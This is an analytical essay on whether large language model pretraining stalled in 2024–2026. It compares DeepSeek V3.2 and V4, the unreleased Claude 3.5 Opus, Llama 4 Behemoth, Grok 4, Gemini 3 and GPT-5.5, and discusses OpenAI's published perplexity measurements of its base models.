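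On SWE-bench Verified, the software repair test, V3 solved 42.0% of the problems. V3.2, which can answer with its reasoning switched off, solved 72.1% without reasoning and 73.1% with it, so almost none of the 31-point improvement depends on the reasoning mode. Some of the improvement probably comes from the test setup rather than better training. DeepSeek tested V3 with a fixed repair procedure and V3.2 with software that lets the model work in many steps and use tools. Reasoning made a bigger difference on Terminal-Bench, where it raised V3.2's score on command-line tasks from 37.1% to 46.4%.

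DeepSeek also held V3.2 back on purpose. During reinforcement learning it penalised long answers, because they make a model slow and expensive to run. It then built an experimental version, V3.2-Speciale, with a weaker penalty:

| Test | V3.2 | V3.2-Speciale |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 93.1% (16,000 tokens) | 96.0% (23,000 tokens) |
| GPQA Diamond | 82.4% (7,000 tokens) | 85.7% (16,000 tokens) |
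| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.1% (21,000 tokens) | 30.6% (35,000 tokens) |

Speciale scored 3.3 points higher on GPQA but used more than twice as many tokens. The longer output may not account for the whole gain, since DeepSeek trained Speciale only on reasoning tasks and added material on mathematical proofs. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.9% on the same test with about 8,000 tokens. By the end of 2025, DeepSeek could still improve models built on the V3 base, but on a test like this each added point took many more tokens.

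### Sparse attention: the same quality for less money

V3.2-Exp, released in September, was mainly an attempt to make the model cheaper. DeepSeek found that it performed about as well as V3.1-Terminus. The two models also had similar ratings in November on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers.

The saving comes from attention, the part of a model that relates each token to the ones before it. In ordinary attention, every token looks at all earlier tokens, so a text of L tokens takes work proportional to L². V3.2 uses sparse attention instead:

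1. A small, fast component called the indexer gives every earlier token a score for how relevant it is to the current one.
2. The model picks the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores.
3. The full attention calculation runs on those tokens only.

At the end of a text of about 131,000 tokens, the main calculation covers 64 times fewer tokens than before (131,072 ÷ 2,048). Total compute falls by less than that, because the indexer still has to process every token, though it uses little compute on each, and the rest of the model needs as much compute as before. The reduction is small for short texts.

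V3.2 needed continued pretraining because an already trained model can't start skipping most of its input without losing performance. DeepSeek first froze the rest of the model and trained the indexer on 2.1 billion tokens to match the original attention. It then trained the whole model on 943.7 billion tokens to adapt it to using only the selected tokens.

DeepSeek's comparison of V3.1-Terminus and V3.2 covers the cost of running the models, not the prices customers pay. It is based on DeepSeek's own service on H800 chips, with an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

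This work was useful for research as well as for the product, because generating long answers with less computation also reduces the computation needed for reinforcement learning. The researchers gave this as a reason for replacing the old attention mechanism, which they considered an obstacle to both post-training and serving users. They then used a version of the same sparse attention in V4. At a length of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's computation for each new token, despite being a larger model.

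### What the old base couldn't provide

The V3.2 paper reports that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less total compute, which the team planned to fix with more pretraining. The paper also says that the model usually needed more tokens than Gemini 3 Pro to produce work of the same quality, and that it remained weaker on complex tasks.

V4, which followed in April 2026, came with two bases trained from scratch. By the usual formula, V4-Pro's pretraining took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times V3's, and V4-Flash's took 2.5 × 10²⁴, about a quarter less than V3's. These are the scores of the base models, before post-training:

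| Test | V3.2's base | V4-Flash's base | V4-Pro's base |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 28.3% | 30.1% | 55.2% |
| FACTS Parametric (factual recall) | 27.1% | 33.9% | 62.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 65.5% | 68.3% | 73.5% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 62.8% | 69.5% | 76.8% |
| MATH (mathematics) | 60.5% | 57.4% | 64.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 87.6% | 86.9% | 87.5% |

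The larger base helped most with facts. V4-Pro's base roughly doubled the V3.2 base's scores on both factual tests, while its mixed-reasoning score was unchanged. The same pattern appeared after post-training. At the highest reasoning effort, V4-Pro beat the much smaller V4-Flash by only two points on GPQA (90.1% to 88.1%) but by 24 points on SimpleQA Verified (57.9% to 34.1%). GPT-4.5 had also improved most clearly on factual knowledge, so this is probably where extra pretraining helps most reliably. V4-Pro was still 18 points behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on SimpleQA Verified.

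V4-Flash's base model beat V3.2's on 17 of the 24 tests that DeepSeek reported, although it took less compute to train than V3 and has fewer than half as many parameters. Better data and methods had made the old base out of date, so a lab would have had reason to pretrain again even without more chips.

V4's results also show how much scores depend on answer length. With reasoning switched off and a limit of about 8,000 tokens, similar to V3's, V4-Pro scored 72.9% on GPQA, compared with 59.1% for V3. V4-Pro therefore gained about 14 points over V3 under similar length limits, and another 17 when it could reason at length.

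The new base models were harder to train. DeepSeek had described V3's pretraining as remarkably stable and never had to return to an earlier checkpoint. During V4's training, the loss spiked repeatedly, and returning to an earlier checkpoint didn't prevent further spikes. The researchers found two fixes that worked but admitted they didn't fully understand why. Such problems can delay a base model by months, so a delay doesn't necessarily mean that bigger models have stopped improving.

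*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) introduced another new base in September. In DeepSeek's own tests, the new base matches V4-Pro's while using far fewer parameters per token. DeepSeek's first new bases after V3 had come about 16 months later, and this one followed about five months after those. The version names are misleading, because V3.1 continued an old base while V4.1 has a new one.

### Can DeepSeek stand for the other laboratories?

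DeepSeek shows that a company can keep improving its models for a year without pretraining a new one from scratch. That makes it more believable that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for everything from o1 to GPT-5, as reported. It can't confirm the report, since OpenAI could have got the same results in other ways.

DeepSeek's releases can't show whether very large pretraining runs were disappointing. V3 used about a ninetieth of the training compute estimated for GPT-4.5, and V4-Pro about a thirtieth. A company at that scale can triple its compute and see clear gains even if richer competitors are struggling to gain anything from larger runs.

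DeepSeek and OpenAI may also have had different reasons for keeping an old base. DeepSeek had restricted access to the best chips, while OpenAI had a far larger stock. A chip shortage could explain DeepSeek's 16-month wait, but only if DeepSeek was using most of its chips for other things. At V3's efficiency, the cluster that trained V3 could have done the basic computation for both V4 models in about 200 days. The chips would also have had to run experiments, reinforcement learning and a popular service, and V4's instability must have caused some delay.

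In its researchers' opinion, DeepSeek was not keeping up with the frontier during its year on one base model. In December 2025 they wrote that the gap between closed and open models seemed to be widening, and they partly blamed open developers for spending too little on post-training. They later estimated that V4 was three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning.

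## Claude 3.5 Opus, Llama 4 Behemoth and Grok 4: other very large models

DeepSeek's training runs were too small to show whether the largest runs were disappointing. GPT-4.5 is the best-known case, but three of OpenAI's competitors also worked on very large models in 2024 and 2025. Anthropic promised Claude 3.5 Opus and never released it. Meta previewed Llama 4 Behemoth and then dropped it. xAI released Grok 4, but it wasn't clearly better than smaller models.

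### The missing Opus

Anthropic sells Claude in three sizes, called Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, from smallest to largest. It released all three sizes of Claude 3 in March 2024. When it launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, it said Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Opus would follow later that year.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet already left little reason to use Claude 3 Opus. It solved 64% of the problems in one of Anthropic's internal programming tests, compared with 38% for Claude 3 Opus, and ran twice as fast at a fifth of the price. *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (22 October 2024) announced the promised Haiku and an upgraded Sonnet but didn't mention Claude 3.5 Opus.

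By then Willison and others had noticed that phrases such as "coming soon" had disappeared from some of Anthropic's web pages about the model. In Bloomberg's November report, republished by NDTV as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI*, a spokesperson said this was a marketing decision to show only models that were available and benchmarked. Anthropic released its next Opus model, Claude Opus 4, on 22 May 2025, more than 14 months after Claude 3 Opus. *Live blog* (Willison, 2025) records Amodei telling the launch audience, "We haven't had an Opus model in a while."

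Anthropic kept improving Sonnet in the meantime. The October upgrade raised its score on SWE-bench Verified, the software repair test, from 33.4% to 49.0% at the same price and speed. GPT-4.5, which came out four months later and cost ten times as much per output token, scored 38.0%. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than this Sonnet and saw that as "a big disaster". Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May. Sonnet 4 scored 72.7%, more than double Sonnet's score 11 months earlier, at the same price.

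Anthropic hasn't said which of these Sonnets had new base models. In November 2024, Amodei told the Lex Fridman Podcast that Sonnet's progress in programming came from both pretraining and post-training (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*). He also said that a company that improves its pretraining methods can fairly quickly make a better pretrained model of the same size. Anthropic may therefore have trained new medium-sized base models while customers waited for a large one. If so, a long gap between Opus models wouldn't mean an equally long gap between base models.

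### Disappointing, or kept for other work?

Bloomberg, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that Anthropic had run into difficulties with Claude 3.5 Opus. One of them said that after training, the model did better on tests than the old Opus, but by less than it should have, given its size and how much it cost to build and run.

A month later Patel and colleagues wrote that Claude 3.5 Opus had performed well and improved as much as scaling laws predict. In their account, Anthropic used it to write training data for the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to score that model's answers during training. Sonnet got much better and still cost about the same to run, so there was little reason to sell the more expensive Opus.

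Neither account describes a failed training run, and both may describe the same test results. A model can perform exactly as a scaling law predicts and still not be worth its price, as seems to have happened with GPT-4.5. Understanding AI said both accounts were probably true. It noted that Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus, $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $4 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, so a company that can move most of a large model's ability into a smaller one has little reason to sell the large one. But it argued that Anthropic would have released a dramatically better model at whatever price made it profitable.

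Anthropic's later behaviour supports that last point. When it released Claude Opus 4, it charged five times as much as for Claude Sonnet 4, although the two had similar scores. These are the results without extended thinking, Anthropic's name for long reasoning before an answer, from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* (2025):

| Test | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 72.5% | 72.7% |
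| GPQA Diamond (science) | 74.9% | 70.0% |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 87.4% | 85.4% |
| MMMU (questions with images) | 73.7% | 72.6% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 33.9% | 33.1% |

Anthropic said that Opus 4 was still the better model in most areas, and it advertised the model mainly for long tasks. One customer, Rakuten, had it work alone on a programming job for seven hours. Still, Anthropic was willing to sell a large model with a modest lead on standard tests. If it wouldn't sell Claude 3.5 Opus, either that model's lead was even smaller or something else had changed by May 2025, such as the supply of chips. I'd guess its lead was smaller, but I'm going only on prices and test scores, because Anthropic has never published results for Claude 3.5 Opus.

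### What Amodei said on record

In the November podcast, Amodei said that, as far as he knew, Anthropic still planned to release Claude 3.5 Opus, but he wouldn't give a date. He protested that only three months had passed since the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though it was closer to four or five. He also listed the steps before a release: pretraining, which takes months on tens of thousands of chips; post-training, which often takes effort to get right; trials with customers; safety tests inside and outside the company; and the engineering needed to serve the model. A problem at any of these stages could have delayed Opus.

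In January 2025 Amodei appeared to reject the SemiAnalysis account. He wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and that its training had not involved a larger or more expensive model, "contrary to some rumors". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* treats this as a denial that Anthropic had used Claude 3.5 Opus to make training data for Sonnet.

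Amodei's dates make it less clear which version of Sonnet his denial covers. He wrote that Sonnet had been trained 9 to 12 months earlier, roughly January to April 2024, which fits the June version. Patel and colleagues were writing about the October version, and Anthropic probably did at least some of the work on that one after April. But Amodei was answering rumours, and the prominent rumour was about the October version. He also described Sonnet as still ahead of DeepSeek's model, which sounds like the version then on sale. It therefore seems more natural to read the denial as covering the October version too, which would remove the main reason Patel and colleagues gave for Anthropic keeping Opus private. The claim that Claude 3.5 Opus taught Sonnet has been reported, but it is disputed.

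Amodei came closest to explaining the missing model in a general remark about AI companies, though he didn't name any model. He wrote that they have many more chips than they use for their headline models, and sometimes use the extra ones to train larger models that aren't ready yet or need more than one try.

### How an unreleased model can teach others

Even if Anthropic didn't do what SemiAnalysis described, the method works. For programming, Patel and colleagues describe a common version called rejection sampling:

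1. Engineers give the large model a list of programming topics, and it writes problems about them.
2. The model writes several possible solutions to each problem.
3. Software runs the solutions and keeps only those that work.
4. The smaller model trains on the solutions that remain.

A large model can also act as a judge. Meta had an earlier version of Llama 3 give pass or fail marks for correctness and style to code that couldn't be tested by running it, such as rough outlines of programs. In reinforcement learning, a smaller model can be trained to earn higher marks from the judge. Better judges produce better training data, so a company benefits from having the best possible judge even if no customer ever uses it.

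Teaching can be affordable when selling isn't. Suppose a company needs 10 billion tokens of finished examples and throws away nine out of every ten that the large model writes. At the $75 per million tokens that Anthropic charged for Claude 3 Opus, the cost is

100 billion tokens × $75 per million = $7.5 million

and the company pays it once. If customers then use a trillion tokens, they pay $15 million at Sonnet's price, compared with $75 million at Opus's. (The token counts are invented, and the company's own costs would be lower than its list prices.)

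Keeping the teacher model private may also stop competitors from training their own models on its output. Patel and colleagues think many open and Chinese models caught up quickly because their developers had trained them on text written by GPT-4.

### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta is the clearest example, because it said openly that it was using an unreleased model as a teacher. On 5 April 2025 it released two models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, and previewed a third, Behemoth, which was still in training. All three are mixtures of experts. Willison (2025), in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, gives these sizes:

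| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token |
|---|---|---|
| Scout | 109 billion | 17 billion |
| Maverick | 400 billion | 17 billion |
| Behemoth | 2 trillion | 288 billion |

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said he wasn't aware of anyone training a larger model, as R&D World reported. That may have been true of the number of parameters, but it wasn't true of training compute. Lockwood, in *Llama 4*, writes that Meta trained Behemoth on more than 30 trillion tokens with 32,000 GPUs. The usual formula then gives

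6 × 288 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

which is about twice the usual estimate for GPT-4 and only a sixth of the rough estimate for GPT-4.5. If the GPUs were H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, the basic computation would have taken about seven weeks.

Meta taught the two smaller models by a more direct method than writing examples. In ordinary pretraining, a model learns only from the token that actually came next in a text. In this kind of distillation, it also learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. Suppose a sentence reads "she poured the tea into the cup". Ordinary training rewards the model only for "cup". A teacher might give "cup" a probability of 60% and "mug" 25%, so the student also learns that "mug" would have made sense. Training reduces

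L = −Σ p(v) × log q(v)

where p(v) is the probability the teacher gives to token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum covers every token the models know.

But the teacher also has to process all the text. Behemoth needs about two operations per parameter, or 576 billion, for each token. Training Maverick on the same token takes six per parameter, or 102 billion. Running the teacher therefore takes more than five times as much compute as training the student.

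Meta got around this with what it called codistillation. It trained the students on much of the same text as Behemoth, so it could reuse calculations it was already doing to train Behemoth. Capacity Media's *Meet Meta's Llama 4* quotes Meta as saying that this covered most of the students' training data, and that it ran Behemoth separately only on new text. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), which draws on Meta's announcement, describes Behemoth in the same way. Behemoth had helped to train two released models before its own training was finished.

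Meta claimed Behemoth beat GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests, according to Constellation Research's *Meta launches Llama 4 suite, ups ante in LLM wars*. The forum post *Meta releases Llama-4 herd of models* lists LiveCodeBench, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond among them, and notes that Claude's reasoning mode was switched off. This was a fair comparison of models without reasoning training, but customers could already buy reasoning models that did much better on such tests. Zuckerberg said Meta was still developing its own reasoning model. Reinforcement learning on Behemoth would have been expensive, since each token took about 17 times as much computation as on Maverick.

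Meta gave no release date for Behemoth in April. Reports of a delay followed, and the model never came out. Lockwood writes that Meta abandoned it because it performed poorly. He is a harsh judge and also calls GPT-4.5 a failure, but the Llama 4 models Meta did release had problems too. Maverick reached second place on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers, but R&D World cites a TechCrunch report that Meta appeared to have entered a special conversational version instead of the one it released. Meta released its next frontier model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, about 12 months after Llama 4.

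If Behemoth performed poorly, that is weak evidence that scaling had stopped working, because Meta had used only about twice GPT-4's compute, and OpenAI, xAI and probably others had used more.

### Grok 3 and Grok 4

xAI went much further with Grok 3, in February 2025. One Useful Thing's *A new generation of AIs* describes it as the first model known to have used ten times as much training compute as GPT-4. The newsletter reported that Grok 3 had the highest test scores of any base model so far, and took this as a sign that scaling still worked.

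But it also found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same month, had similar scores and seemed smarter in use. Anthropic told the newsletter that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, though Anthropic's future models would be much bigger. xAI had shown that building on a bigger base model could give very good results, but Anthropic had matched them on a much smaller budget.

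Grok 4 followed in July 2025, about five months after Grok 3. xAI said that it had kept the Grok 3 base and raised the compute for reinforcement learning to about the scale of pretraining, so the new version number did not mean a new base model. Grok 4's declared knowledge cutoff of November 2024 is consistent with this, since xAI could have trained a base with that cutoff in time for Grok 3.

xAI used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining. Laboratories had once used about 1% as much compute on post-training as on pretraining, and DeepSeek put the figure at a little over 10% for V3.2 at the end of 2025. At xAI's level, reinforcement learning is no longer a small addition, because tripling it would double the model's total compute.

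Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 cost about $500 million. Anthropic said it had spent "a few tens of millions" of dollars on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is less than a tenth as much if the phrase means under $50 million. Some people suggested that Grok 4 had used 10²⁷ FLOP, but Transformer considered this dubious and cited other estimates closer to 10²⁶.

Transformer reported that people hadn't judged Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 had the advantage of coming out a month later, but Claude Opus 4 was already on sale. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown thought xAI had "tried to brute force their way to a result", since good algorithms are hard to find and money is "costly, but easy". Others suspected Grok 4 lacked improvements in training methods that competitors had found through experiments. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning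 at Anthropic, has said a company needs such experiments before committing to a long, expensive training run.

The extra compute may also have been too small an increase to help much. Using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining only doubles the total. If all compute counted equally on the logarithmic curve used for GPT-4.5, doubling it would bring about 30% of the gain from a tenfold increase. Reinforcement learning had helped far more than that when laboratories were using very little of it. Grok 4's results suggest that this early advantage was running out, but results from one company can't rule out xAI's choice of methods or training tasks as the cause.

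### How the three cases compare

| | Claude 3.5 Opus | Llama 4 Behemoth | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | June 2024 | April 2025 | July 2025 |
| Outcome | kept back | dropped | released |
| Base model | not disclosed | new (documented) | Grok 3's (documented) |
| Taught other models | reported, disputed | documented | not known |
| Gap between the company's releases | over 14 months, Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4 | about 12 months, Llama 4 to Muse Spark | about 5 months, Grok 3 to Grok 4 |

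xAI, which reused its base model, had the shortest gap. The longer gaps at Anthropic and Meta support one part of the slowdown claim, that very large models were late, but they affected customers differently. Anthropic's customers got four new Sonnets before or alongside the next Opus. Meta had no comparable line of smaller models to offer its customers, so losing Behemoth left it far behind.

All three companies ran into the problem that had hurt GPT-4.5, a much cheaper model that did nearly as well. For Anthropic that was its own Sonnet, while Meta and xAI had to compete with other companies' models. None of the three large models shows what a hundredfold increase over GPT-4's compute would have achieved. Even the doubtful figure of 10²⁷ FLOP for Grok 4 is only about 40 times GPT-4's compute.

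A missing release is also poor evidence of how well the training run went. A company may keep back a good model because it is too expensive to serve, and use it to improve cheaper ones. But a model used this way isn't necessarily good. Meta used Behemoth as a teacher for both Scout and Maverick, and still gave up on it.

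## Gemini 3 and GPT-5.5: the return to new base models

Most of the very large models of 2024 and early 2025 either disappointed people or never came out. Google and OpenAI had more success with Gemini 3, released in November 2025, and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. Both models reportedly owed a lot to new pretraining. In November 2026, OpenAI also published measurements of its base models going back to GPT-3.5, which let outsiders check whether its pretraining had stalled.

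### From Gemini 1.0 to Gemini 3

| Model | Announced | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 | 6 December 2023 | |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15 February 2024 | 71 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11 December 2024 | 300 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 104 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 238 |

Google announced a new numbered Gemini about every six months on average, but the gaps varied a lot. The longest, between Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 2.0, lasted most of 2024. That November, nine months after Gemini 1.5, Bloomberg reported that the next Gemini was falling short of Google's expectations. Gemini 2.0 followed about four weeks later, starting with Flash, a smaller and cheaper model. Starting with the smaller model fits Bloomberg's account fairly well, though Google may have had Flash ready first.

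A year later, The Information credited the quality of Gemini 3 to improvements in pretraining. Even Sutskever, who had predicted the end of pretraining as people knew it, mentioned rumours in a podcast that month of a new pretraining method behind the model. Google documented the new base in its model card, which states that Gemini 3 Pro isn't a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model. The model's knowledge cutoff is January 2025, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, so anyone going by cutoffs would have missed the new base, as they would have with GPT-4.5.

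Gemini 3 suggests that the trouble Bloomberg reported with Google's earlier model was temporary. The report may still have been right, because Google had a year to fix the problem. Google hasn't published Gemini 3's size or training compute, so nobody outside the company knows how much of the gain came from a bigger training run and how much from better data or methods. The claim in 2024 was that *bigger* models were bringing smaller gains, and an improvement from better data or methods at the same size wouldn't contradict it.

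### Shallotpeat and Garlic

Gemini 3 worried OpenAI. The Information reported that Altman told his researchers to expect "rough vibes" and "temporary economic headwinds", and that OpenAI had recently struggled with pretraining. Many researchers think better pretraining is the key to making a model generalise to subjects its training data didn't cover. If they're right, OpenAI couldn't expect to compensate indefinitely for a weak base model by training it on more mathematics and programming tasks.

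The Information also reported two OpenAI code names that autumn. OpenAI hoped to fix faults in its pretraining with a model called Shallotpeat, and an earlier attempt was rumoured to have failed completely. Garlic, which became public in early December, built on those fixes. By January 2026, Kourabi and Patel were writing that OpenAI had solved its pretraining problems.

All of this rests on reports rather than documentation, and OpenAI hasn't said which released models, if any, came from Shallotpeat or Garlic. Still, the reports make it harder to argue that OpenAI kept its old base for so long purely by choice, because a company happy to rely on post-training would have had no reason to keep trying to repair its pretraining.

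### GPT-5.5

OpenAI released its next big base model, code-named Spud, as GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, 420 days after GPT-4.5.

The Next Web called GPT-5.5 OpenAI's first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5, but didn't attribute the claim to the company. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) advertises "a new class of intelligence for real work" but doesn't describe a new base. OpenAI says it trained the model with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems, but it could have used those for post-training alone. The company was much more open about GPT-4.5's new base.

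The new base therefore counts as reported. Some support comes from OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, who described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time, according to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4, which was then seven weeks old:

| Test | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 75.1% | 82.7% |
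| Expert-SWE (long programming tasks, OpenAI's own test) | 68.5% | 73.1% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairing real software) | 57.7% | 58.6% |
| OSWorld-Verified (using a computer) | 75.0% | 78.7% |
| GDPval (professional tasks, wins or ties against experts) | 83.0% | 84.9% |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 (advanced mathematics) | 47.6% | 51.7% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (the hardest problems) | 27.1% | 35.4% |

GPT-5.5 improved on every test, but by less than one point on SWE-Bench Pro, where Claude Opus 4.7 was well ahead with 64.3%. The more expensive Pro versions were even closer together. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, compared with 38.0% for GPT-5.4 Pro. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro 161.7 and GPT-5.4 Pro 158.6, with overlapping uncertainty ranges.

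These are good results for seven weeks, though the improvement is far smaller than the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Customers were again comparing a new base model with an old one that had already had a lot of post-training.

GPT-5.5 still had some weaknesses. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026) describes a test of 100 questions that sound plausible but make no sense, such as how a change in code formatting will affect customer retention. GPT-5.5 clearly pushed back on about 45% of them, no better than GPT-5.4, and the Pro version managed only about 35%. Peter Gostev, who runs the test, suspects that beyond a certain model size, performance on it depends on the later stages of training, which would mean that a better base model wouldn't fix the problem.

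### Price and speed

OpenAI charged $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, twice GPT-5.4's prices. But Artificial Analysis found that the new model used about 40% fewer tokens, as The Decoder reported, which makes the cost of the same work

2 × 0.6 = 1.2

times what it was before, or about 20% more. OpenAI was now selling a new, reportedly fully retrained base at a fifteenth of GPT-4.5's input price and a fifth of its output price, with reasoning training included.

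OpenAI also said that GPT-5.5 took no longer per token than GPT-5.4 in real use. Because it writes 40% fewer tokens, it should finish many jobs sooner. The company noted that larger models are often slower, which hints that GPT-5.5 is the larger of the two, but OpenAI did not give either model's size.

Equal speed is poor evidence of equal size here, because OpenAI had changed how it ran its models. It used to split the requests on each chip into a fixed number of chunks. Then its programming agent, Codex, analysed several weeks of customer traffic and wrote rules for dividing the work more evenly, and the system produced tokens more than 20% faster as a result. OpenAI had also designed the model for the newer Nvidia systems from the start.

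### What perplexity measures

Scores on tests like these reflect both pretraining and post-training. To measure a base model alone, laboratories check how well it predicts text they kept out of its training data. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's results in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026. He wanted AI companies to agree not to exceed certain limits, based partly on this measure, until they could better understand and monitor their models.

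Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Do this for each token in the text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tᵢ)

where N is the number of tokens and p(tᵢ) the probability the model gave to token i, the one that actually came next. L is the log-perplexity, which is the same thing as the loss in a scaling law. Perplexity itself is e raised to the power L. Lower is better for both.

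Suppose a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30. Their average, the log-perplexity, is 1.07, which gives a perplexity of 2.9. On average, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between three equally likely tokens. Most of the log-perplexity comes from the token it gave a probability of 0.1.

OpenAI uses a fixed sample of its own code as the test text. Pachocki's post gives most of the values below. Microsoft's value comes from thezvi's newsletter article *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The last column is the geometric mean of the probabilities, e^(−L).

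| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 | 44% |
| The OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |

The increase from 40% to 47% is per token, and the probabilities multiply, so over a passage of 100 tokens a fall of 0.15 in log-perplexity makes the correct text e¹⁵ (about three million) times more probable. Log-perplexity can't fall to zero, because some of what programmers write is unpredictable. Pachocki doesn't know how low it can go, but he expects that as models approach the limit, smaller and smaller reductions will correspond to larger gains in ability.

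### A stall in OpenAI's base models

OpenAI's data covers 13 models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), researchers at METR fitted two straight lines to the data for the released models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

Even the slow rate overstates the improvement in 2024 and 2025. A fall of 0.022 a year comes to about 0.07 between the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and February 2026. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was 0.08. A fitted line doesn't have to pass through the individual points, but this suggests that there was little improvement in the three years after GPT-4. thezvi also reads the chart as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

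OpenAI's own measurements show a stall, at least in the base models behind most of the products it sold from 2023 to the end of 2025. The exception is GPT-4.5, which scored about as well as GPT-5.5 did 14 months later.

Raschka concluded from the same chart that pretraining is *not* reaching a plateau. He is also right, because he was asking whether pretraining can still produce better models. If it had stopped doing so in 2024, GPT-4.5 should have scored about the same as GPT-4 despite using roughly 12 times the compute. The larger run produced a better base, but after withdrawing GPT-4.5, OpenAI sold models with weaker bases for the rest of 2025.

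The chart plots the models by date, so it can't show how much they improved per unit of compute. Raschka would like to see the same data plotted against training compute. A flat stretch on the current chart looks the same whether a company's large training runs failed or it didn't do any.

Post-training made up for much of the weakness of OpenAI's base model. Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5.2 Pro came out 23 days later and scored 155.1, although its base model was hardly better than GPT-4's by OpenAI's measure. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and GPT-5.2 Pro uses a lot of compute on each answer, but OpenAI had at least matched the model whose pretraining it was so worried about.

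### How far to trust the curve

A change of tokenizer may have exaggerated the stall. OpenAI adopted a new one with GPT-4o, and thezvi notes a concern that the published figures may not correct for it. Suppose a piece of code takes 1,000 tokens with the old tokenizer and a model scores 0.91, for a total of 910. If a new tokenizer cuts the same code into 950 longer tokens, and the new model predicts the whole piece exactly as well, its score per token is

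910 ÷ 950 ≈ 0.96

which looks worse. (The 950 is invented.) Some real progress after GPT-4 could be hidden this way. The problem wouldn't affect comparisons between later models with the same tokenizer, so it can't explain why GPT-4.5 did so much better than GPT-5.2. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, has suggested measuring bits per byte of text instead, which doesn't depend on how the tokenizer cuts the text up.

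The choice of test text matters too. A model trained on more code will probably predict code better, whether or not it has improved at anything else. OpenAI warns that how well GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code is a poor guide to their general abilities, because of what it trained them on. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but accepts that it's possible, since OpenAI admits that the amount of test data is small.

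Other companies have started to publish comparable figures. Microsoft tested MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's data with the same tokenizer, and it scored close to the GPT-5.6 Sol base. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 2026) includes a loss curve for Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer. Loss falls over time there too. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so a limit based on it would have missed most of what OpenAI achieved between o1 and GPT-5.2.

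### Catching up in 2026

The fast improvement in 2026 could have several causes, including AI speeding up its own development. OpenAI attributes most of it to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, though it says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models.

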